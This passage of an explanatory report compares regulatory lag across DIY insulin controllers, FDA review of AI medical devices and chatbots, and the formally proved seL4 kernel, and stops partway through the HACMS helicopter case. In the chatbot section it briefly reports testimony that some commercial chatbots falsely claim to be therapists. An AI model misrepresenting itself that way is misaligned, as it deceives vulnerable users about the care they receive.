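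Researchers also lack records of what each aircraft carries. Kenny left out amateur-built aircraft for this reason. Some homebuilders install certified instruments, and many pilots of factory-built aircraft carry uncertified portable devices, so whether an aircraft is homebuilt or factory-built doesn't reliably indicate what equipment is in the cockpit.

The approvals since 2016 make a better comparison possible, because owners of the same model can now choose between traditionally certified instruments and ones from the amateur-built market. Researchers would need to know which instruments each aircraft had and how its owner used it. They would also need about 50,000 aircraft-years in each group, or 5,000 aircraft flying for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the fatal accident rate, if the usual rate is one per 1,000 aircraft-years.

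## Insulin pumps: patients who built their own controllers

Researchers can compare approved and unapproved insulin controllers much more closely than they can with aircraft instruments, because patients' own sensors record how well each controller works. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it every day. Too little insulin can let acids build up in the blood, a dangerous condition called diabetic ketoacidosis, while too much can lower glucose so far that the patient has a seizure, passes out or dies.

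By the early 2010s, patients could wear an approved continuous glucose sensor and an approved insulin pump, but they still had to work out most doses by hand. Some patients and relatives who could program wrote software to calculate doses and gave it away. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance* describes them as frustrated with the slow pace of innovation in diabetes care. They organised under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting.

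### From a sensor reading to a dose

Loop, an iPhone app, is one of the most popular of these controllers. It uses the sensor's glucose readings to forecast glucose levels. The forecast combines the rise expected from food, the fall expected from insulin already in the body, the current trend, and a correction for recent forecasting errors. Loop then raises or lowers the basal rate, the steady trickle of insulin that the pump delivers all day. Users must still enter their meals, so engineers call this a hybrid system.

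In an example with invented figures, the sensor reads 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and the target is 100. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40. The 1.5 units still active from earlier doses will lower it by 60, and a snack will raise it by 40. The forecast is therefore 160, and 1.5 more units would bring it down to the target.

AndroidAPS, a similar app for Android phones, would not give all 1.5 units at once. According to AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features*, the largest single automatic dose is the smallest of three amounts:

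- half the insulin required, which is 0.75 units here;
- a set number of minutes of basal insulin, which is 0.5 units for 30 minutes at one unit an hour;
- the room left under the user's limit on active insulin, which is 1 unit if the limit is 2.5.

The app would give 0.5 units and then wait for new readings. If the sensor is reading 60 too high, the true forecast is 100, so the patient needs no extra insulin, and the mistaken dose lowers glucose to a harmless 80. If the error continues, the limit on active insulin stops the app once it has given one extra unit. Glucose is then 60, which is low but not yet an emergency. As the earlier insulin wears off, though, the app can give more, so an error that lasts for hours can still cause an overdose.

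AndroidAPS also limits the basal rate to a fixed maximum of 2 units an hour for a child, 5 for a teenager and 10 for most adults, according to its German guide, *Wichtigste AAPS-Funktionalitäten*. The developers of OpenAPS, the first of these projects, used no machine learning. They used the same dosing arithmetic that patients and their pumps already used, so a patient could check the system's decisions by hand.

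### The timeline and the lag

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand connect their software to a pump and name the project OpenAPS |
| 2015 | Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others develop Loop |
| 2016 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the first hybrid system, Medtronic's 670G |
| 2018 | Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, announces that it will seek approval for a version of Loop |
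| May 2019 | The FDA warns patients against unauthorised systems |
| December 2019 | The FDA authorises a second system, Tandem's Control-IQ |
| December 2020 | Tidepool submits Tidepool Loop |
| January 2023 | The FDA clears Tidepool Loop |

Lewis gave the first date in Beyond Type 1's interview *The Future of OpenAPS with Dana Lewis*. The project history on the OpenAPS site lists autumn 2013, which probably refers to an earlier version that only gave advice. Lewis used that version for about a year before closing the loop (letting the software command the pump directly).

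The first approved hybrid system therefore came one to two years after OpenAPS. It remained the only one approved for about three years, according to *FDA Authorizes a Second Artificial Pancreas System* by the diabetes research charity JDRF.

Loop took seven to eight years to get FDA clearance. The FDA received the application on 17 December 2020 and cleared it 767 days later, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*. Tidepool had expected a decision during 2021. But the review took up less than a third of the total time. Nobody announced a plan to seek approval before 2018, and Tidepool then spent more than two years preparing, partly because it had to collect evidence from users.

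Even after clearance, Tidepool needed a partner with a compatible pump, because it makes only software. According to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*, Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their joint project in 2023, and Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pump, put its resources into its own automated system. Tidepool Loop was still not on sale in March 2024, more than eight years after volunteers released the original.

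The lag in what approved products could do was shorter than Tidepool's own lag, because rival controllers reached the market while Tidepool waited. The FDA had approved a system with automatic dosing by the end of 2016, and the remaining question was how well it worked compared with the home-built ones.

### How many people switched

Estimates of the number of users vary with the counting method. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* puts users of the three main home-built systems at about 1,500 in 2019. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) gives up to 9,000 for Loop alone by February 2020, based on orders for the RileyLink, a small radio that connects the phone to the pump. Some of those radios may have been spares or no longer in use. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact*, from January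 2025, estimates more than 10,000 users.

Perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people had tried a home-built controller by 2020. The FDA said in its warning that millions of Americans used glucose sensors and insulin devices. Even if all 10,000 lived in the United States, they would be at most half a percent of that group, though they would be a larger share of the people who wore both a pump and a sensor.

Few Loop users had switched from an approved controller. Lum and colleagues asked 547 new Loop users about their past equipment, and only 37, or 7%, had used the 670G. At that rate, about 600 of the 9,000 Loop users would have made that switch. Most of the others went straight from manual dosing to Loop, even though an approved alternative existed by then. They kept their approved pumps and usually their approved sensors, and replaced only the part that set the dose.

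Technical barriers limited the number of users. Patients had to build the app themselves, and at first Loop worked only with certain Medtronic pumps that had a security weakness allowing unsecured remote commands. Volunteers added support for the Omnipod in April 2019 after months of testing, and 90% of the participants studied by Lum and colleagues used only that pump. Lower cost and more choice over settings still attract users now that approved systems are common. Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life*, surveyed 62 AndroidAPS users in Brazil.

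### What happened to the patients

Doctors often judge a controller by time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A severe low is an episode of low glucose that leaves the patient too impaired to treat it without help. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the CREATE trial, which tested AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm.

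| | Loop study | CREATE trial |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, with no control group | Randomised, with a control group |
| Participants | 558 new users aged 1 to 71 | 97 patients aged 7 to 70 |
| Comparison | The same people before they started Loop | 53 patients with a sensor and pump but no home-built controller |
| Length | 6 months | 24 weeks |
| Time in range | From 67% to 73% | From 61% to 71% with the controller; from 58% to 55% without |
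| Severe lows | 51, in 35 people | None in either group |
| Ketoacidosis | No confirmed cases | None in either group |

Loop users spent about an hour and a half more each day with their glucose in the target range. They had severe lows at a rate of 18.7 per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before they joined the study. That tenfold fall probably overstates the improvement, because participants recalled the earlier episodes themselves, whereas the researchers checked the later ones. Some people may also have started Loop because of a bad period that would have ended anyway. The researchers attributed only one of the 51 severe lows to Loop.

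Participants chose to use Loop, which affects the results. About 70% of those who reported their income had a household income of at least $100,000, and most participants already had good glucose control. People with good control have less room to improve, so the average gain may understate what Loop could do for others. But the participants may also be better at noticing and fixing problems, so Loop may be less safe for others than it was for them. Another 241 people enrolled but did not qualify for the analysis, mostly because they supplied too little data, and 14% of those who did qualify stopped sending data within six months. If Loop worked badly for these people, the results would not show it.

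Studies of established users exaggerate the benefit further, because people who dislike a controller stop using it. In the FDA's decision summary for Tidepool Loop (reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics), existing users had their glucose in range 79% of the time and new users 73%, but the existing users were already at 78% when the study began.

CREATE avoids much of this problem because it assigned the controller at random. After adjustment, patients who got the controller spent 14 percentage points more of the day in range than the control group (95% confidence interval 9 to 19), or 3 hours 21 minutes. Many participants had little or no experience with automated insulin, according to the American Diabetes Association. They were still volunteers, and because the researchers supplied the system, the trial did not test whether patients make dangerous mistakes when they build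 their own. Lewis, who co-founded OpenAPS, was also one of the researchers.

The absence of severe lows in CREATE is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 44 patients with the controller contributed only about 20 person-years. By the formula for failure-free tests, having no severe lows in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per 100 person-years, which is not far below the rate in the Loop study.

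CREATE also compared the home-built controller with no automation, so it didn't measure how far approved controllers trailed. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a British comparison of 30 people using home-built systems with 38 using Medtronic's 670G. The home-built group spent 78.5% of their time in range and the 670G group 68.2%, a difference of about two and a half hours a day. Patients weren't assigned at random, so their skill and motivation may explain part of the difference.

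More recent evidence suggests the approved systems have caught up. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, found similar glucose control in young people in British Columbia who used home-built controllers and those who used Tandem's approved system. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, reached a similar view after reviewing a randomised crossover trial of AndroidAPS in 20 adults.

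### Approving the sensor, pump and controller separately

Before 2018 the FDA approved automatic dosing software only as part of a complete, fixed system, which it placed in its highest risk class. It then created separate categories for sensors in March 2018, pumps in February 2019 and controllers in December 2019, according to MedTech Dive. The first device in each category had to go through a procedure for new types of device, but later ones could use the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

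Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* lists the rules for controllers. A controller may normally take readings only from a cleared sensor and command only a cleared pump. Its maker has to specify how the parts communicate and show that dosing stays safe if the connection fails. This separation resembles partitioning in aircraft but is weaker, because a controller has to act on whatever the sensor reports. The FDA therefore relies on accuracy requirements for the sensor.

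The categories also let developers build on earlier reviews. Tidepool gave the FDA a plan for testing new pumps and sensors, with pass marks set in advance, and can add any device that passes without another application. The FDA also approves plans for future changes to medical AI.

DEKA, an American engineering company, gained even more from earlier evidence. It moved Tidepool's algorithm from the phone into its own pump and rewrote it in another programming language. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, DEKA ran both versions through about a million simulated days, and they behaved equivalently on 99.76% of them. Engineers traced the differences on the other 2,400 or so to rounding. DEKA could then rely on Tidepool's study of patients instead of running its own.

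The dates in RegDataLab and in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database show how long some of these reviews took.

| Device | Submission | Days to decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidepool Loop | First | 767 | RegDataLab |
| DEKA pump | First | 627 | FDA |
| Insulet controller | Later version | 265 | RegDataLab |
| Control-IQ | Later version | 111 | RegDataLab |
| DEKA pump | Later version | 89 | RegDataLab |
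| DEKA Loop | Adapted from Tidepool Loop | 82 | RegDataLab |
| Control-IQ+ | Later version | 68 | FDA |
| iLet controller | Later version | 57 | FDA |

The six follow-up reviews typically took about three months, while both newcomers waited around two years. So the categories seem to help companies that build on an approved device much more than companies applying for the first time. It is harder to tell whether the categories work better than the old rules, because the FDA had approved only one hybrid system under those. Favourable decisions on controllers did become more frequent, reaching 20 by April 2026, for eight companies. Demand and better sensors may have contributed to the increase.

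Reusing evidence also carries over its weaknesses. Only 175 people in the Loop study were old enough for Tidepool Loop and kept to its permitted settings at least 90% of the time. The FDA considered the study too small to compare rates of severe events, and its participants too white, well educated and well off to represent all patients. It planned to order a further safety study once Tidepool Loop was in use. That study hadn't started when the FDA cleared DEKA Loop in March 2024, because Tidepool Loop wasn't on sale, so the FDA decided to order one from DEKA as well.

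### Why the switching did little recorded harm

Most home-built controllers replaced manual dosing, which is itself dangerous. In the Loop study, 18% of participants reported at least one episode of severe low blood sugar in the three months before they started using Loop. An unapproved controller therefore did not have to be very safe to be an improvement. The potential gain would be much smaller for someone who could get a modern approved system instead.

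The users also had strong reasons to be careful, since they or their children would suffer from any mistake. Volunteers helped newcomers set up their systems, and AndroidAPS withholds its small automatic doses until the user reaches the ninth in a series of objectives. Frequent readings show whether glucose is falling, and a patient who notices in time can eat something sugary or turn the controller off. Dose limits slow the fall, so someone is more likely to notice. But these protections are weaker at night and for young children, and 67 participants in the Loop study were under seven.

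Nobody kept a complete record of harm among home users, so the number of injuries is unknown. The FDA's 2019 warning described one serious case, in which a patient needed medical attention after an insulin overdose. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) reports that the patient used an unauthorised device to convert an approved sensor's signal into glucose values, which an unauthorised automated dosing system then acted on. Visible feedback protects users only while the sensor data are accurate, because a patient who sees the same wrong reading that the controller uses gets no warning.

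## Medical AI: cleared devices and general chatbots

Insulin controllers are a small part of the medical software the FDA reviews. By June 2026 the agency had issued 1,614 authorisations for AI-enabled devices, 76% of them in radiology (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). A typical product marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray or removes noise from a scan. Since late 2022, doctors and patients have also been able to ask general chatbots almost any medical question, though the FDA has not reviewed these chatbots.

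### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Many devices in the lowest class and some in the middle class need no review before sale, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. The others normally take one of three review routes. The counts come from Alshahrani.

| Route | For | What the maker must show | AI authorisations |
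|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Devices similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That general rules and rules for that kind of device can control its risks | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Evidence that the device is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |

Authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, so review has not kept AI out of hospitals. But Alshahrani grouped the list's 1,614 entries into 1,195 distinct products, which suggests that about a quarter of the authorisations were for new versions of products already listed.

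The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, not counting days spent waiting for the company. UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, got 510(k) clearance in 85 days in 2025, according to the FDA database. Follow-up reviews of insulin controllers took about as long. Fibresolve, the first AI device of its kind, looks for a lung disease on CT scans. It has a De Novo submission number from 2022 and was authorised in 2024, as Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*.

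The 510(k) route can be quick partly because it often requires little new evidence from patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) describes a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and only three had results on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Another study found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Most of these devices therefore have much weaker evidence than level A aircraft software, so their short reviews don't show that high assurance would be quick.

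### The wait for the first of a kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first companies to bring a new kind of device to the FDA spent 34% longer in approval, or 7.2 months more, than the companies that followed them. Those figures imply about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern estimated that a delay that long adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

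Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Few AI devices existed when the article appeared, so the 7.2-month figure may not apply to them. The finding about guidelines matters more here, because the FDA has not yet published any for devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images.

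Later companies also benefit from the pioneer's work. Of the 40 De Novo authorisations for AI devices, 22 created categories that later submissions used, for a total of 181 clearances. A company that expects competitors to follow it cheaply has some reason to let another company go first.

Lighter rules can bring in more companies. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied device types for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements. New technologies increased in number and quality, especially those from small firms with little regulatory experience. However, evaluators already understood these established device types.

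### Approving changes in advance

Makers generally lock AI devices after authorisation, so the software does not go on learning from new patients, according to *AEGIS*. A maker that wants to change the software usually needs a new 510(k) or a supplement to its original approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. In 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts:

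1. a description of the changes the maker may want, such as retraining on images from another brand of scanner;
2. a protocol for developing and testing each change, including the result that permits release;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests control the risks.

Later, the maker carries out a listed change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission. If it fails, the old version stays in use. The regulator thus grants incremental credit before the new version exists.

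Fibresolve is an image classifier with such a plan. It decides from a CT scan whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that doctors struggle to distinguish from more than 200 other diseases. The first version used only the scan. For the second, the maker, IMVARIA, added another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The new version had to meet these conditions:

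- It had to detect more than 30% of IPF cases and correctly rule out IPF in more than 80% of other patients, the same minimums as for the original.
- No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data.
- On both measures, the statistical margin of error had to exclude a loss of 10 percentage points or more.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

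| | First version | Second version | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPF detected, of 83 cases | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| IPF correctly ruled out, of 217 others | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The worst plausible losses were 1.2 and 0.5 points, so the second version passed. It didn't have to be better, and the small improvement could be due to chance. With the same margin of error, a version that detected four fewer cases than the original would also have passed the 10-point comparison, so the plan also needs fixed minimums. IMVARIA also has to compare updates with the version the FDA authorised. If each version only had to come close to the one before it, small losses could add up over several updates.

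IMVARIA employees co-wrote the study, which reused the 300 patients from the company's evidence for the original authorisation. Reusing a test set saves time, but a developer who tries several new versions on it may pick one that happens to suit those patients. The assessor then lacks the fresh sample that the failure-free testing formula requires.

### Few plans, and narrow ones

Most makers have not used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorised the first of these in the third quarter of 2023 and finalised its guidance in December 2024, so some makers may not have had time to prepare a plan.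 Dabek and colleagues conclude that there are barriers nobody has identified. Perhaps a plan saves little when a repeat 510(k) takes only about three months.

Plans also exclude the changes that would do most to keep a device near the capability frontier. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that plans don't give general permission for software that learns by itself, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* adds that makers can include only changes they foresee when they apply. In 2021 the maker of an X-ray classifier could easily have planned to retrain it on more X-rays, but few would have planned for software that discusses the X-ray with the patient, which would be a new intended use anyway.

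### Whether the FDA has authorised a language model

In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Three months earlier, UpDoc had announced that the FDA had cleared its app, which the company says uses "patient-facing large language models".

The two statements may be compatible. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) compares the announcement with the public record of the December 2025 clearance. Patients can report their glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, but separate software calculates the insulin instructions from their doctor's rules. The record mentions a "Conversation Service" without naming a language model. UpDoc didn't have to test the app on patients because the FDA accepted it as equivalent to an older dose calculator. Innolitics could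 not confirm that the announcement and the record describe the same version.

This design is a form of partitioning. Under its change control plan, UpDoc may not alter the fixed dosing logic. But the calculator depends on what the conversation software passes to it. If a patient says that she skipped last night's dose and the software records that she took it, the calculator will follow its dosing rule correctly but use false information.

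The FDA has also cleared a product based on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes software that detects and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs. A fixed set of findings is easier to test than free text. Software that drafts radiology reports is at an earlier regulatory stage. One such product received a breakthrough designation in November 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review but doesn't allow sales.

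In August the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should regulate generative AI devices. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency's discussion paper is not even draft guidance. The FDA thinks these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so it is considering assessing them much as medicine assesses doctors, with exams, supervision and public reporting. It may also accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

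The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so one would expect it to object to strict rules. MedTech Dive has more direct evidence of delay. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who follows the industry, said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are staying with products that don't need FDA review until the agency explains what it will require.

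Four years after ChatGPT's release, the FDA has authorised no device for open-ended medical conversation, so the lag for that task is still growing. Slow reviews can't be the main reason if companies are holding back their applications. As with machine learning in aviation, the regulator and the industry have not yet agreed on what test these devices must pass.

Meanwhile, the FDA has created an official exemption through a pilot called TEMPO. The agency may choose not to enforce some requirements for digital devices offered to a limited group of patients through a particular Medicare payment programme. In return, makers give the FDA data from real use, according to The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device*. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

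### Why general chatbots need no clearance

Under American law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company needs authorisation to sell a program that diagnoses pneumonia, but usually not to sell a general assistant, even if users ask it about the disease. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit.

The boundary has also moved for tools aimed at doctors. Since 2016 the law has exempted some decision-support software for health professionals if it doesn't analyse medical images and the professional can check the basis for each recommendation. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the law as requiring a tool to offer several options. In January 2026 it said it would not enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the tool meets the other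 conditions. Companies can therefore sell doctors more language-model products without clearance, as long as the products show the basis for their recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

General assistants are also gaining medical features. According to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, subscribers can connect their lab results and health records to Anthropic's Claude, which will summarise their history, explain the results and prepare questions for an appointment.

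Many people already use chatbots for their health. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study had used a model for mental health. The share who have asked about any medical matter is probably higher. Counting every doctor who uses a chatbot at work would overstate how many have switched from cleared devices to chatbots, because some only want help with a letter. A better measure would be how often doctors ask a chatbot to do something that a cleared device could have done.

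### Strong results on simulated cases

Language models can now be very good at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports the results of a study of its system MAI-DxO, published that month in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

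These results are good evidence that the frontier is well ahead of anything the FDA has authorised for general diagnosis, but weaker evidence about safety in use. In a simulated case, someone has already collected the facts and knows the diagnosis. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly or ignore the advice. Most people who consult a chatbot at home also lack the extra software that Microsoft built around its models.

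Published cases also involve people who turned out to be ill, but most people with a headache have nothing serious. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 100 users has a dangerous illness, and that a chatbot recognises 90% of those cases but raises a false alarm for 10% of the other users. Among 10,000 users it would correctly warn 90 and wrongly alarm 990, so only one warning in 12 would be right. A test that included only sick patients would not reveal these false alarms. To measure safety, researchers would have to follow real users and count missed illnesses, unnecessary tests and injuries. Shroff's figures show that hardly any cleared devices have passed that kind of test either.

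### Lag or convenience

For most medical questions, chatbot users had no approved AI tool to switch from. Most authorised devices are for radiology and are sold to hospitals, not patients. Someone wondering at midnight whether a rash needs a doctor is probably choosing between a chatbot, a search engine and waiting until morning. Chatbots are free or cheap, cover every subject and are already on people's phones. A cleared app for rashes would have only some of these advantages, even if it were as capable as the best chatbot.

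The lag in cleared products is a more plausible reason for people to use general chatbots when a specialised product would clearly be useful but companies are holding back, as they may be in mental health. Even there, people may use chatbots mainly because human therapists are expensive or fully booked.

If the FDA dropped its requirements, most of these people would probably keep using the same chatbots, in which case the rules aren't pushing them towards something more dangerous. The rules could still do harm by keeping purpose-built medical chatbots off the market, if those would be safer than general ones. It is hard to know whether they would be, since Agnew also told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

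Studying UpDoc's patients may show how much lag matters. The company has named Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health as its first customers. Researchers there could ask patients how often they consult a general chatbot about their insulin before and after they get the app. If patients mostly stop, they probably used a chatbot because they had no approved tool; otherwise, the chatbot's breadth and convenience probably matter more.

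## Mathematically proved software: the seL4 kernel and AI-written proofs

A test shows what a program does with one input, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. The Orange Book required proof only of a system's design. In July 2009 researchers in Sydney finished proving the code of a whole operating-system kernel, seL4. The proof took about 20 person-years, and the team had to repair it whenever they changed the kernel. Two researchers working with AI have since proved another small kernel in 102 days.

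### What the proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves as much as possible to other programs. It shares out memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and controls what each program may use. The software that operates disks and network cards runs outside it. This kept the kernel to 8,700 lines of C, a common programming language, and 600 lines of assembly code.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The top level, the abstract specification, defines what each operation does. The middle level adds data structures and algorithms, and the bottom level is the C code. The proof shows that each lower level does only what the level above it allows. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run any waiting program next, and the code always runs the one at the front of a queue. The code is correct as long as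 every program in the queue is waiting. Isabelle, a proof-checking program, verified every step of the proof, which is about 200,000 lines long.

It follows that seL4 never crashes, never gets stuck in a loop and never lets an attacker take over by sending it a malformed request, provided the proof's assumptions hold. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which turns C into machine instructions), the assembly code, the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team later extended the proof to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler any more. The team also proved that a suitably configured seL4 stops programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission. But *Formally Verified Software in the Real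 World*, an article on systems built with seL4, says the proof does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long another one takes.

The proof work also exposed 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an attempt to move seL4 to another type of processor. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

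### What it cost, and how fast the kernel runs

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took 20. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into seL4 itself. Those 11 person-years work out to about three lines of code per working day, within the range of two to six that specialists managed on an early security project.

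In 2014 Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 per line, or about $3.1 million, and estimated that a second kernel would cost $127 per line. The industry's rule of thumb for evaluation at the second-highest Common Criteria level, which doesn't require proof of the code, was $1,000 per line. (The 2009 paper gave $10,000, which the team later corrected as a typing error.) The comparison makes seL4 look somewhat cheaper than it should, because its figure leaves out the documents and fees of a formal evaluation. Proof was still expensive compared with ordinary development. The post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), on the seL4 team's blog microkerneldude, says that a similar kernel without a proof had cost a half to a third as much.

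Proof had only a small effect on everyday speed. The proved version of seL4 needed 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, compared with 206 for OKL4, a related kernel that used hand-written assembly code. But the fastest unproved version of seL4 needed only 188, so the proved version was about a fifth slower than the best one available. Klein and colleagues saw no reason why they couldn't prove the remaining improvements, but said they might never do so because the gains were often too small to justify the work.

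The kernel lost more speed in its slowest responses. The team could guarantee only that seL4 would respond to a signal from a device within about half a millisecond. They thought they could cut this to a tenth, but only by letting the kernel pause in the middle of more operations, and most of the extra proofs would have been hard and taken a lot of work.

### Cheap updates and expensive ones

The proof relies on more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. One is that the queue of programs ready to run contains only programs that can run. After each change, the developers' computers recheck the whole proof and show which parts no longer hold. The rest stays valid, so the developers keep credit for it without having to persuade an evaluator.

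| Change to seL4 | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| Small local speed improvement | 2–3 days |
| New operation that combines existing ones | Less than a week |
| Faster route for delivering messages | 5 person-months |
| New scheduling method | 9 person-months |
| One-time permissions to reply | 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 person-years |

The first two changes each took about a day to program and needed little proof work because they didn't affect the invariants. Adding reply permissions changed less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much proof effort as the original kernel. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under tightly controlled conditions, and much of the proof relied on that. The new feature created and deleted them during ordinary message passing, so the team had to prove many invariants again for the whole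 kernel.

The last change in the table was larger, adding 37% to the kernel's prototype and modifying another 12%. It took about 32% of the earlier proof effort, so it needed several times less effort for its size than the reply permissions did. Most of the old invariants needed only minor adjustments, although the team had to add new ones.

Because of this extra work, developers tried out changes in an experimental copy and discussed them with the proof team before adding them to the main version. Some features went unproved for years. The team began a version for x86 processors, the type in most PCs, before it finished the original proof in 2009, but the x86 version was still unproved in 2014. Support for multiple cores was also experimental, and a formal argument covered large parts of it but not all. Proofs about multiple cores are much harder because one core can change data while another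 is using it.

According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, seL4 later ran on seven types of processor, but the full set of proofs was up to date for only one. A customer who needed a different processor could use an unproved version from the same developers, and would then be switching from proved to unproved software without changing supplier, perhaps without even noticing. A count of how many products run each version would show how common this is.

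### A helicopter with hostile software on board

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether a proved kernel could protect a machine full of unproved software. Its largest test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it. In 2013 a team of professional attackers gained enough access to the original system to have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

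One computer flew the helicopter, while a second, the mission computer, communicated with the ground and ran the camera. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages:

1. They put all the old software, unchanged, in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This didn't make it any safer, but it prepared for the next stage.
2. They divided the software among several virtual machines that could exchange only limited messages.
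3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground, to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux.

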